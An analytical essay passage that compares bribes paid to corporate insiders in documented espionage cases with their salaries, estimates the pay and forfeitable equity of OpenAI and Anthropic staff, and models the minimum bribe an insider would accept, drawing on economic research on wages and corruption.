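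The Saudis lost little when Abouammo left Twitter. The day before, on 21 May 2015, Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer who could see more user data than Abouammo, looked up the same @mujtahidd account. Alzabarah wanted to work in Saudi Arabia, and Abouammo had introduced him to Binasaker. When Twitter questioned Alzabarah that December, he fled to Saudi Arabia with his family and took a job at the crown prince's foundation, which Binasaker ran. He has never stood trial, so the charges remain unproven. If they are true, the Saudis replaced Abouammo with an insider who had more access, and who may have been drawn mainly by a job that cost them very little.

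There were many possible replacements. Peiter Zatko, who led Twitter's security from 2020 to 2022, later alleged that about half of the company's 10,000 employees had access to live systems and user data.

### Chips, payroll software and smaller sums

In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced German Aksenov, a former employee of the chip equipment maker ASML and the semiconductor company NXP, to three years in prison for sharing technology with a contact in Russia. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) says the files he shared included information on setting up microchip production lines. He had worked in the industry from 2015 to 2024. Dutch intelligence reported that he was in contact with an officer of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

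Lyons, writing for The Register, cites earlier press reports that the former ASML engineer received €40,000, about $44,000. An engineer with his experience probably earned more than that in a year, and he had shared files over a long period. But prosecutors could not prove that he sold anything. Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025) reports that the court gave him a shorter sentence because it lacked evidence that he was paid. Prosecutors had asked for four years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment for sharing company secrets*. If he was paid nothing, he belongs with the unpaid spies who make up more than half of Herbig's cases.

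Chinese memory-chip makers have offered South Korean engineers far more than that, usually as salaries. Prosecutors in Seoul alleged that the Chinese company CXMT paid a former Samsung researcher about 2.9 billion won (roughly $2.5 million at the time) over six years, including a signing bonus and share options, for helping it to copy Samsung's technology. Average pay at Samsung was then somewhat over 100 million won a year, so CXMT would have been paying him about four times as much. Part of this was for engineering work that CXMT could have bought legally, and it is not known how much was for the secrets.

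A rival can also pay an insider to stay in his job and pass on information. Rippling and Deel are American companies that sell payroll and personnel software. In April 2025 Keith O'Brien, who had worked on payroll for Rippling in Dublin, said in a sworn statement that Deel had paid him €5,000 a month for information about Rippling's business. Rippling had already sued Deel, alleging that the spying lasted more than four months. If so, he probably received between €20,000 and €25,000. Deel denies wrongdoing, and O'Brien had good reason to cooperate with Rippling because it had caught him before he made his statement.

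At that rate O'Brien would have received €60,000 in a full year, plausibly close to what a payroll manager in Dublin earns, so he would have nearly doubled his income while keeping his job. Sinovel offered Karabasevic a similar deal, but O'Brien actually got the money, in monthly payments. Paying monthly also suited the buyer, who could stop as soon as the information stopped coming.

### Criminals who offered money for access

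Criminal groups usually want an insider's access so they can steal data or lock a company's files and demand a ransom. Since they hope to make millions from one attack, they can promise a lot of money to someone with an ordinary salary.

In the summer of 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian citizen, travelled to Nevada to meet an employee of Tesla's factory near Reno. He offered the employee $500,000, and later $1 million, to help a criminal group get malware into Tesla's network. The employee told Tesla, which went to the FBI. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to about ten months, which he had already served.

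The final offer of $1 million was more than ten years' pay for anyone earning less than $100,000. His refusal doesn't necessarily mean that this was too little. He may have doubted that criminals would pay once they had what they wanted, and since he couldn't have sued them, the offer could have seemed worth much less to him.

Criminals claiming to belong to the ransomware group Medusa offered Joe Tidy, a BBC reporter who covers cybercrime, 15 per cent of any ransom in return for access to the BBC's systems. They then raised the offer to 25 per cent and suggested demanding 1 per cent of the BBC's revenue as the ransom. The BBC takes in a little under £6 billion a year, so Tidy's share would have been around £15 million. The criminals also offered to deposit half a bitcoin, then about $55,000, as a guarantee. Tidy published the exchange in September 2025.

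The group would have paid Tidy a share of the ransom only if the attack succeeded and the BBC paid. It offered to risk only $55,000 of its own money, as the deposit, which is probably less than a year's pay for an experienced BBC correspondent. Tidy told his employer, and the group got nothing.

The criminals who targeted Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, chose people on much lower pay. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that they had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' personal data, which they used to trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. They then demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. The company refused, offered a reward of the same amount for information leading to the criminals' arrest, and estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

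A later lawsuit by customers alleged that one agent, who worked for a contractor in India, received $200 for each photograph of a customer's details. Support agents there typically earn a few hundred dollars a month. At $400 a month, two photographs would bring in a month's wages and two dozen would bring in a year's, so the agent could have made more than a year's pay within days. Each alleged payment was far smaller than those made to the spies in the last section. The allegation is unproven, and the other agents may have had different terms.

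These agents worked for a contractor rather than for Coinbase. Coinbase's engineers in the United States may have earned fifty times as much, but paying them well did not protect the company against bribes to the agents, who could see the same customer records.

### People who were already highly paid

Anil Kumar and Anthony Levandowski are the closest comparisons to well-paid AI staff, because both had large incomes and a lot to lose. But their cases are unusual, since neither sold secrets to a stranger.

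Kumar was a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, where clients trusted him with confidential plans. Raj Rajaratnam, a friend from business school, ran Galleon, a hedge fund that traded technology shares. Kumar admitted giving him inside information about McKinsey's clients in return for about $500,000 a year, paid through an account abroad. Rajaratnam also gave him $1 million for tips about the chipmaker AMD's purchase of the graphics-chip company ATI in 2006. Galleon made around $20 million from that deal, so Kumar received about 5 per cent of the profit.

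Kumar received roughly $2 million in total, or about $3.3 million in 2026 dollars. Senior partners at McKinsey probably earned well over $1 million a year at the time, so his regular payments from Rajaratnam came to less than half his annual pay, and the total was less than two years' pay. He received several times as much as Abouammo in dollars, but less relative to his income.

Kumar's testimony at Rajaratnam's trial helps to explain why a rich man would take such a risk for a modest addition to his income. He said Rajaratnam had remarked on how hard Kumar worked and how much he travelled, and had told him he was underpaid. Kumar was well paid by most people's standards, but he spent much of his time among executives and investors who were far richer. A high salary may do little to make someone feel well paid if the people around them earn ten times as much. The approach also came from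 a friend, who described the money as payment for advice, so Kumar could begin without thinking of himself as taking bribes.

Kumar lost far more than he had gained. He pleaded guilty in 2010, agreed to forfeit more than $2 million, and lost his career at McKinsey. A judge gave him two years' probation because he testified against Rajaratnam, who received an eleven-year prison sentence.

Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of the project's files in late 2015, left in January 2016 and founded a self-driving truck company called Otto. Uber agreed to buy Otto that summer in a deal reportedly valued at up to $680 million in Uber shares, depending on Otto's results. No bribe to him is on record. In 2020 Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one internal document about the project's progress. A judge sentenced him to eighteen months in prison, but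 President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it.

Google had already paid Levandowski bonuses of about $120 million, so his pay was probably closer than anyone else's in this section to that of the highest-paid AI researchers. He still took the files and left. The $680 million was the maximum value of the whole company, which he shared with others, and Uber denied using Google's files, so the figure can't be treated as the price of the secrets. The deal does suggest that a stake in a new company can bring somebody like Levandowski more money than any ordinary bribe.

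Arbitrators ordered Levandowski to pay Google $179 million over his departure, more than his bonuses, and he filed for bankruptcy. A highly paid insider may therefore stand to lose much of what they have already received as well as future pay, a total much larger than a year's salary, but Levandowski either failed to see this danger or thought he could avoid it.

### What separates the cheap cases from the dear ones

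The table compares the payments with the insiders' lawful pay. It leaves out Maegerle and Spitler, who had retired, and Levandowski, because it is unclear how much of the Otto deal was payment for Google's secrets. Where an insider's salary is not public, the ratio is a rough estimate based on what people in similar jobs earn.

| Case | Years | Payment | In 2026 dollars | Yearly pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
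| Karabasevic, cash | 2011 | €15,000, received | $30,000 | about $140,000 | 0.15 |
| Karabasevic, job | 2011–17 | $1.7 million, promised | $2.4 million | about $140,000 | 12 |
| Abouammo | 2014–15 | $242,000 in cash and a watch, received | $335,000 | about $80,000 | 3 |
| Aksenov | to 2024 | €40,000, reported but unproven | $45,000 | not public | probably under 1 |
| Former Samsung researcher | six years | 2.9 billion won, alleged | $3 million | over 100 million won (Samsung average) | about 25 |
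| O'Brien | 2024–25 | €20,000 or more, received by his own account | $22,000 or more | not public | probably under 0.5 |
| Tesla employee | 2020 | $1 million, offered and refused | $1.3 million | not public | probably 10 or more |
| Coinbase support agent | to 2025 | $200 a photograph, alleged | $200 | about $5,000 | 1 after 25 photographs |
| BBC reporter, deposit | 2025 | $55,000, offered and refused | $56,000 | not public | probably under 1 |
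| Kumar | about 2004–09 | about $2 million, received | $3.3 million | probably over $1 million | under 2 |

Whether the sum exceeded a year's pay depends on which sum you use. Among the people who certainly received money, Abouammo and Kumar probably got more than a year's pay and Karabasevic got much less. The largest sums relative to pay were in job offers and in a bribe that the employee turned down.

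Insiders have been offered the most when the payment was disguised as a lawful job. Sinovel promised Karabasevic more than eighty times as much in salary as he received in cash, and CXMT allegedly paid the Samsung researcher about 25 years' worth of average Samsung pay, while Abouammo's bribes came to about three years of his own pay. The buyer gets an engineer's work as well as the secrets, and the insider can bank and spend the money without having to explain it. But the insider has to trust the buyer to keep its promise, since Karabasevic, for example, could hardly have sued Sinovel for breaking it.

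Buyers who want continuing access tend to pay in instalments that are modest compared with the insider's salary. O'Brien described a monthly fee, and Kumar received the equivalent of a second, smaller salary. Buyers who want something only once, as the criminals did at Tesla, can offer the full sum at the start because they will never need the insider again. The FBI's reported $7 million for the file on Hanssen would fit the same pattern. The evidence is limited, though, because the Tesla employee refused the money and nobody knows whether the criminals would have paid it. And Karabasevic, who handed over AMSC's most valuable software, got only €15,000 in cash.

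Higher pay seems to go with larger bribes in dollars. An agent in India allegedly sold customers' details for $200 a time, Abouammo received hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Kumar received about $2 million. Bribes do not rise in the same way as a multiple of salary, and Kumar's multiple was lower than Abouammo's. If the pattern held more widely, a company that doubled its staff's pay might roughly double the cost of bribing them but leave them just as willing to accept a year or two's salary. Three people are far too few to establish that, and they sold different things to different buyers. A buyer can also often avoid well-paid staff altogether, as the case of the agents at Coinbase's contractor suggests.

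## What staff at leading AI companies earn, and how much of it they could lose

The average OpenAI employee probably now earns about as much as Anil Kumar did as a senior partner at McKinsey, after adjusting for inflation. Most of that pay comes in shares, as it appears to at Anthropic. Shares are harder to count than a salary because an employee may not own them yet or may be unable to sell them.

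The best figures on yearly pay come from OpenAI, because its British subsidiary has to publish accounts. The best figures on accumulated wealth come from Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

### OpenAI's pay in London and worldwide

British companies must file yearly accounts at Companies House, a public register. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business daily, breaks down the 2025 accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary. The subsidiary had an average of 110 staff, twice as many as the year before. It recorded £87.4 million in wages, £167.8 million in share-based payments and £2.8 million in pensions and other benefits, or about £2.3 million ($3.1 million) per employee. The average in 2024 was £1.1 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超 230 万英镑，堪比英超球星*, a Chinese summary of the Guardian's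 report on the accounts.

OpenAI booked the £167.8 million as the year's cost of its employees' shares, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS explains in *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*. Nobody received it as cash. A company normally estimates an award's value on the day it is granted, then spreads that cost over the years in which the shares vest. An engineer's £4 million award over four years would add about £1 million to each year's accounts, whatever happened to the share price afterwards. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 and at $852 billion the following March, so shares in the 2025 accounts may already be worth much more than the value recorded there.

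The London wages figure is also odd because it averages about £795,000 ($1.06 million), while the highest base salary in OpenAI's recent American visa filings is $685,000. The London figure must therefore include a lot besides base salary. One likely explanation is the one-time bonuses that OpenAI paid in August 2025 to keep staff from leaving, which the Indian broker Angel One mentions in *OpenAI Becomes the Highest-Paying Tech Startup*. If so, wages in a normal year would be lower than in 2025.

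*OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees receive an average of $1.5 million each in shares alone. The figure comes from financial data that OpenAI showed investors and the Wall Street Journal obtained. It implies a total of $6 billion, which is consistent with the same data putting share-based pay at 46 per cent of revenue, since revenue was about $13 billion in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* adds that the average is about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they listed their shares.

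London's £1.5 million in shares per head is about $2 million, a third more than OpenAI's worldwide average. The Argentine news site Infobae and Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* both treat the two figures as matching, although one is in pounds and the other in dollars. London is OpenAI's largest research centre outside the United States, so it probably has more than its share of researchers, which may explain the difference.

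### Researchers, sales staff and contractors

American employers must declare the base salaries of staff they hire on work visas. The business magazine Inc. Russia has summarised OpenAI's declarations, which cover more than 160 posts over four quarters and exclude bonuses and shares.

| Role at OpenAI | Base salary in US visa filings |
|---|---|
| Researchers | $245,000–$685,000 |
| Hardware engineers | $250,000–$555,000 |
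| Software engineers | $170,000–$490,000 |
| Data analysts | $188,000–$405,000 |
| Security specialists | $310,000–$325,000 |
| Finance | $240,000–$260,000 |
| Sales and marketing | $180,000–$290,000 |
| Support engineers and customer staff | $165,000–$240,000 |

These salary ranges are closer together than talk of star researchers suggests. The best-paid support engineer has almost the same salary as the worst-paid researcher, and the highest figure in the table is only about four times the lowest. The visa filings cover only foreign staff, but they are better evidence than anonymous reports on pay websites because they are declarations to the government. Since salaries differ so little, most of the gap in total pay between a researcher and a salesperson must come from shares and bonuses, which neither the filings nor the London accounts break down by role.

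The London accounts of Stripe, a payments company, give a rough idea of what well-paid sales staff earn. Its British arm employed 340 people in 2025, mostly in sales. The Irish Times' *Stripe UK employees paid average salary of £180,800 in 2025* (2026) puts their average total pay at £325,000, although the total staff costs it reports come to nearer £296,000 per person. If a third of OpenAI's London staff worked in sales, marketing and government relations and received £325,000 each, the other two-thirds would have averaged about £3.4 million. The one-third share is a guess, but even a modest number of ordinary salaries would mean that the average researcher earned well above the published mean.

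A few researchers earn far more than that. Infobae reports that pay for top researchers has risen by half since 2022 and in some cases exceeds $10 million a year. The largest sums come from the summer of 2025, when Meta tried to hire its rivals' best people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering OpenAI staff bonuses of $100 million and that nobody had yet accepted. Angel One reports packages from several million dollars up to $1 billion, and the departure of more than twenty people from OpenAI, including an important figure behind ChatGPT.

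Only a handful of people received these offers, and the biggest covered several years. A package of $100 million over four years would be worth $25 million a year if the recipient stayed and Meta's shares held their value. Altman also had an interest in making a rival's offers sound enormous and unsuccessful. The offers are a poor guide to what a typical employee earns, though they help explain why OpenAI paid its existing staff so much more in 2025.

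These averages exclude contractors. The 110 people in the London accounts are the subsidiary's own employees. Guards, cleaners, data labellers and outsourced support agents usually work for a supplier, which pays them the going rate for their job and seldom gives them shares in the AI company. Nobody has published their pay across the AI companies, but there is no reason to expect a guard at an AI company's office to earn much more than a guard at a bank.

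### Anthropic's shares after the listing

Of the two companies, only Anthropic has published a prospectus, the document a company issues before selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, was the first public version. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, and Altman has since said the company will not list this year. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and $88.30 on the second, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

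Anthropic's staff hold most of their equity as stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed exercise price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) counts about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion awards of other kinds. At $83 a share, the average option was worth about $80. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) values the options and other awards together at $232 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so that is an average of about $44 million each.

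That average is higher than what a typical employee holds. It divides the total by the current headcount, although former employees can hold options too, and a small number of people hold much of the total. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports estimates by Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, that about 5,100 employees have more than $1 million in equity, up to 2,800 have more than $10 million and about 600 have more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is slightly more than half the staff, the typical employee would have around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

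Hill's figures come from a model, because the prospectus does not list what individual employees hold. The research firm Sacra, using a slightly lower valuation, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have $1 million or more in *vested* equity. Both estimates can be right, since Hill appears to count all the equity staff have been promised, while Sacra counts only what they already own. If so, at least 2,300 people at Anthropic will have $1 million in equity only if they keep their jobs.

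What staff earn depends at least as much on when they joined as on the job they do. Options Anthropic granted up to 2023 have an average exercise price of 52 cents, and Hill's chief executive told Reuters that early employees in very junior roles should do better than senior people who joined shortly before the listing. IBTimes Australia found a May 2024 advertisement for an administrative business partner that offered a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, with equity as a major part of the pay. Someone who took a job like that could now be richer than a well-known researcher who joined in 2026.

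### What a dismissed employee would lose

An employee caught stealing secrets will first lose any unvested equity. At many technology companies, according to the personal finance site SmartAsset, nothing vests during an employee's first year. A quarter of a four-year award vests at the one-year mark, known as the cliff, and the rest follows in instalments, so someone who leaves after two years keeps half.

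OpenAI used to make new staff wait six months for their first shares but recently told staff it would end the wait, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. The change helps OpenAI recruit, but it also means that new employees begin to secure some of their shares almost immediately.

We can estimate from Anthropic's filings how much of its staff's wealth has yet to vest. At the end of September, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion, or 61 per cent, had vested. The other awards are probably mostly restricted stock units, which become shares when they vest. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that at the end of June Anthropic still had to record $23.7 billion of expense for these units, and that it would have recorded $2.9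 billion if it had gone public that day. Staff had therefore earned only about an eighth of the units by then.

If the same proportions held at the listing price, about $56 billion of the options and $80 billion of the units had not vested, somewhat more than half of everything the staff held. Almost all unvested awards belong to current Anthropic employees, so dividing this sum by the headcount gives a fairer average than dividing the full $232 billion. The result is about $25 million each, though the true figure is probably a little lower because more awards vested between the summer and the listing. A typical employee with around $10 million in total might have $5 million or $6 million unvested.

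New staff could lose the largest share of their equity. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 per cent in the year to September 2026, so at least three in five employees had worked there for less than a year. If Anthropic applies a one-year cliff, none of those newer employees' shares had vested by then. Someone who joined in 2022 may have vested nearly all of their first award and would forfeit only later ones.

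Employees who are dismissed normally keep their vested shares, but they may not be able to sell them yet. When a company lists, it usually forbids staff to sell for some months, a period called the lock-up. Anthropic let most of its staff sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and will let them sell up to another 35 per cent after it publishes its results for 2026. The Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further releases running well into 2027. The seven founders cannot sell most of their shares for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

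Even after these releases, most staff will have to sell through trading plans. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that an employee must agree in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. American rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic will make many employees wait 60. The company wants to prevent insider dealing, but the plans would also delay an employee who learned of an investigation and wanted to sell shares before leaving the country.

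OpenAI's staff still depend on employee share sales. Google DeepMind's staff, by contrast, receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has traded publicly for more than twenty years, so their vested shares are close to cash.

An employee with valuable shares can still be short of money, and may have to borrow to pay the tax on them. SmartAsset gives the example of someone with 10,000 options to buy shares at $10 each when the shares are worth $50. Buying the shares costs $100,000, and with one common type of option the tax authorities treat the $400,000 gain as income, even though the employee has not yet sold anything.

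Some employees have already sold shares, and they would keep that money if they lost their jobs. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors. In August 2026 the press reported another OpenAI share sale, of about $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Together the two sales average more than $3 million for each of the roughly 4,000 people OpenAI employed in 2025, though former staff also took part and some current staff will have sold none.

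Anthropic's shareholders, including current and former staff, sold about $4.7 billion of shares in April 2026 at $25.91 each. By 20 November the price had more than tripled. The sellers missed that rise, but they can't lose money on the shares they sold if the price falls. From the close of the first day of trading to the close of the second, the awards that Anthropic's staff held lost about $26 billion in value, or nearly $5 million for each current employee. The loss per employee was about three-quarters of everything the KGB paid Aldrich Ames, in 2026 dollars.

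AI company employees who are dismissed keep their cash and vested shares, but they could still lose them to a legal claim like the one that bankrupted Anthony Levandowski. A company whose weights had been stolen could easily show losses larger than any employee's fortune. An insider who is caught could therefore lose nearly all their wealth, while one who is only suspected and dismissed would lose just their unvested shares and future pay.

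### The same bribe on different salaries

The table compares four people's pay with Ames's first payment (about $150,000) and his total payments (about $6.6 million), both in 2026 dollars. The official's row repeats Ames's own ratios, calculated without adjusting for inflation.

The junior engineer earns the lowest salary listed for a software engineer in OpenAI's visa filings and has no vested shares. The average employee receives $1.5 million a year in shares and an assumed salary of $300,000. The top researcher earns $10 million a year, nearly all of it in shares. The unvested column shows what the last two would have left to vest halfway through a four-year award if the share price had not changed.

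| Person | Yearly pay in 2026 dollars | Ames's first payment, in years' pay | Ames's total, in years' pay | Unvested equity at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official on $70,000 in 1985 | $210,000 | 0.7 | 36 | none |
| Junior engineer, first year | $170,000 | 0.9 | 39 | the whole first award |
| Average OpenAI employee | about $1.8 million | 0.08 | under 4 | about $3 million |
| Top researcher | $10 million | 0.015 | 0.7 | nearly $20 million |

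Adjusted for inflation, a government official near the top of the pay scale in 1985 earned more than the junior engineer's salary. For that engineer, $150,000 would still be almost a year's pay, as it was for Ames. It would be a month's pay for the average OpenAI employee and less than a week's for the top researcher.

Anthropic is not in the table because its staff's yearly pay is not public. They hold an average of roughly $25 million in unvested equity, about eight times the OpenAI average, mainly because so many of them received awards shortly before the share price rose. A typical employee has less, perhaps $5 million or $6 million, but would still lose almost as much on dismissal as Ames earned from nine years of spying.

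## The view that high pay raises the price

A typical Anthropic employee would lose several million dollars if dismissed, so a buyer would seemingly have to offer a great deal to bribe one. One argument for this view is that people on very high pay seldom have debts that a modest payment would clear, whereas Ames in 1985 and Hanssen in 1999 both turned to Moscow when they owed money. Another is that extra money matters less to highly paid people, since $100,000 would change a support agent's life but make little difference to a millionaire. They also have more to lose, because a conviction would take away years of high earnings as well as their freedom.

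Economists have argued for decades that good pay can keep people honest. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) made two proposals for stopping police officers and other enforcers from taking bribes, one of which was to pay them more and monitor them. In its model, an official gains a fixed sum from a bribe but risks being caught and dismissed. Dismissal loses the official money only if the job pays more than they could earn elsewhere, so the employer has to pay a premium, which economists call an efficiency wage. The premium has to be larger if the bribe is larger or the official is less likely to be caught.

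The employer can also defer the premium. *Corruption Dynamics* (Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2012) explains that a pension has the same effect as a higher wage, because an official who wants to collect it later has a reason to cheat less now. Unvested shares should work in the same way. Becker and Stigler recognised that the premium could be expensive and suggested recovering the cost by charging new recruits an entrance fee. A start-up does something similar when it persuades engineers to accept a lower salary in return for shares.

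### A formula for the reservation price

Becker and Stigler asked how much an employer must pay to keep an employee from taking a bribe of a given size. A buyer needs to know the smallest bribe that an insider on a given salary would accept. We can find it by comparing what the insider can expect from accepting an offer with what they can expect from refusing it.

Suppose a buyer offers a payment B. The insider thinks there is a chance p of capture, which would cost them the payment and a further loss L. Otherwise they keep B. In both cases they bear a cost M for betraying their employer, and gain I if they want the buyer to succeed. Accepting is therefore worth (1 − p)B − pL − M + I on average. Refusing is worth nothing, or −K if the buyer would harm them for it. The insider accepts if

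B ≥ (pL + M − I − K) / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the reservation price, and every term in it except p is a sum of money:

- p is the insider's own estimate of the chance of capture, over the whole time they would be working for the buyer.
- L is the forfeitable stake plus whatever the insider would pay to avoid prison and disgrace.
- M is the distaste for betrayal, or the smallest sum that would make up for it if capture were impossible.
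- I is the value the insider places on the buyer's cause.
- K is the harm the insider expects from refusing, to themselves or to relatives.

I and K, covered in the next two sections, can lower the price to zero or below. For someone who acts only for money and has no scruples, M, I and K are all zero, and the formula becomes pL / (1 − p).

For example, three such people might earn $70,000, $1 million and $3.1 million a year. The last figure is the average pay at OpenAI's British subsidiary. Each person thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of being caught, would lose ten years' pay if convicted, and would pay $5 million to avoid prison.

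| Yearly pay | Ten years' pay | Total loss L | Reservation price | Price in years' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | $0.7 million | $5.7 million | about $1.4 million | 20 |
| $1 million | $10 million | $15 million | about $3.8 million | 3.8 |
| $3.1 million | $31 million | $36 million | $9 million | 2.9 |

With these numbers, higher pay raises the price of a bribe, but much less than proportionally. The best-paid person earns 44 times as much as the worst-paid but costs only about six times as much to bribe. Each extra dollar of yearly pay adds $2.50 to the price, and the fear of prison adds $1.25 million whatever the person earns. That fear accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the lowest price and only about a seventh of the highest.

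The price is higher if richer people also value their freedom more. If the person on $3.1 million would pay about $221 million to stay out of prison, 44 times as much as the person on $70,000, the price rises to around $63 million. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A rich person gives up a more comfortable life by going to prison, but much of what prisoners miss, such as their children, has little to do with income.

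Ten years' lost pay is also a high estimate for someone who is only dismissed. A researcher whom several AI companies want to hire could find a similar job within a month. That person would lose the difference in pay between the two jobs plus any unvested shares, which could be far less than ten years' pay. Losing the full ten years' pay requires something worse, such as a conviction or a reputation for theft that no rival will overlook.

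The price depends even more on p, the chance of capture the person expects. If the person on $3.1 million thinks that chance is 5 per cent instead of 20 per cent, the price falls from $9 million to $1.9 million, about half the price for the person on $1 million who still expects 20 per cent. The risk also grows with time, and a 5 per cent chance of capture each year becomes a 37 per cent chance over nine years, about as long as Ames spied.

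Ames's first payment shows that real prices can be far lower than these. His salary was worth at most about $210,000 in 2026 dollars, and he accepted about $150,000. If avoiding prison was worth $5 million to him and he stood to lose ten years' pay, the formula implies that he put the chance of capture at no more than about 2 per cent. He may well have thought so, since he planned to deal with the KGB only once. He may also have feared prison less than the formula assumes, or valued something in the deal besides the money.

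The formula also assumes that the insider trusts the buyer to pay, and Tesla's employee may not have. Someone earning $1 million who thought there was only a 50% chance of being paid would need an offer of $7.5 million instead of $3.8 million.

### When extra money matters less

The argument so far has treated a dollar as worth the same to everyone. The view that high pay raises the price is stronger if an extra dollar matters less to people who already have a lot of money. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which doubling someone's wealth adds the same satisfaction whether they start with $100,000 or $10 million.

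Let W be the insider's wealth, including the value of the pay they expect to earn. If they are captured they are left as badly off as someone with a fraction s of that wealth, counting prison as if it were a further loss of money. Leaving aside M, I and K, the insider accepts if

(1 − p) ln(W + B) + p ln(sW) ≥ ln W

Subtracting ln W from both sides leaves only B/W and s, and solving for B gives

B ≥ W × (s^(−p/(1 − p)) − 1)

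The bracket does not depend on the person's wealth, so the price is proportional to that wealth. Suppose again that p is 0.2, and that capture would be as bad as losing nine-tenths of the insider's wealth. Then s is 0.1, the bracket comes to 0.78, and the insider wants 78 per cent of their wealth. For someone whose only wealth is ten years of future pay, that is 7.8 years' pay at any salary. The three people in the table would now want about $550,000, $7.8 million and $24 million.

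Wealthier people's scruples also cost more to overcome in this version. Suppose a person with $500,000 would commit a particular act of disloyalty for $50,000 if there were no risk. A person with $10 million and the same misgivings would want $1 million, because it takes that much to make the same difference to them.

Debt also lowers the price. An insider whose debts nearly cancel out their savings and prospects has a W, and so a price, close to zero. A high earner usually has a large W, but may not if they borrowed heavily against shares that then collapsed.

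Nobody can check either version directly. Under the first, bribes would be a smaller multiple of pay for richer people, while under the second the multiple would stay about the same. Kumar's multiple was smaller than Abouammo's, which fits the first version slightly better, but most of the field evidence on pay and honesty comes from public officials.

### Higher pay across countries

In *Bureaucratic Corruption and the Rate of Temptation*, Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2002) found that corruption, as measured by an existing index, was lower in developing countries where civil servants earned more relative to manufacturing workers. A rise in civil-service pay equal to one to two times the manufacturing wage went with a one-point improvement in the index. Eradicating corruption through pay alone would take civil-service wages of three to seven times the manufacturing wage.

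They used the data to compare two explanations. In the shirking model, which follows Becker and Stigler, officials weigh the gains from bribery against the penalties and choose whatever pays best. In the fair-wage model, officials take bribes only until their income reaches what they consider fair, so a fairly paid official takes none. Keeping officials honest would cost much less under the second model, because the employer would have to pay only a fair wage, not enough to offset the full temptation. But if that model were right, a wage of three to seven times the manufacturing level should not be necessary, unless officials' idea of a fair wage is very high.

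Later studies found weaker effects. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin, 2021), a review of the field, cites an estimate by Van Rijckeghem and Weder that paying officials twice the average private wage goes with an improvement of only half a point on a corruption scale from 0 to 6. It also cites An and Kweon, who followed 43 countries from 1999 to 2008 and calculated that the average country outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have to raise public pay tenfold to reduce corruption to OECD levels. The review also reports that *Do Higher Government Wages Reduce Corruption?* (Le, de Haan and Dietzenbacher, 2013) found less corruption where government pay was higher across a large set of countries, especially in low-income ones. Most leading AI companies employ their staff in rich countries, where the effect was weaker.

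Comparisons between countries can't easily show whether low pay causes corruption or results from it. A corrupt government may pay its officials badly because everybody expects them to live on bribes, or because theft has left it without money. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing officials' pay with that of similar workers in private firms and by following the same countries over time. They found that higher public pay had, on average, no significant effect on corruption.

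The estimates for civil servants cannot show what happens at AI companies' pay levels, because no country pays its civil servants anything like as much. The average OpenAI employee probably earns more than twenty times a typical American wage, so if the figure of three to seven times the manufacturing wage applied to AI companies, they would already pay enough to solve the problem. The crimes also differ, since bribery is a routine part of some officials' work, while selling a company's most valuable secrets is rare and serious. The research on officials is most useful for identifying the conditions under which pay affects them at all.

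### Pay without the risk of dismissal

The clearest evidence on those conditions comes from the public hospitals of Buenos Aires. In 1996 and 1997, 33 hospitals each bought their own supplies, and the city began collecting the prices they paid. Since the goods were simple and standardised, a hospital that regularly paid more than the others probably had a purchasing manager who was taking bribes from suppliers or colluding with them.

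According to *Pay for honesty?* (2008), a brief from the anti-corruption research centre U4, the managers earned an average of $1,295 a month, about $375 more than they could have expected in another job. The researchers found no relation between the size of a manager's premium and the prices the hospital paid. Surveys and interviews made it unlikely that this was because there was no corruption. A better explanation was that the managers had no reason to fear punishment, because the city had not dismissed, disciplined or investigated any of them, though its own data showed large differences in price.

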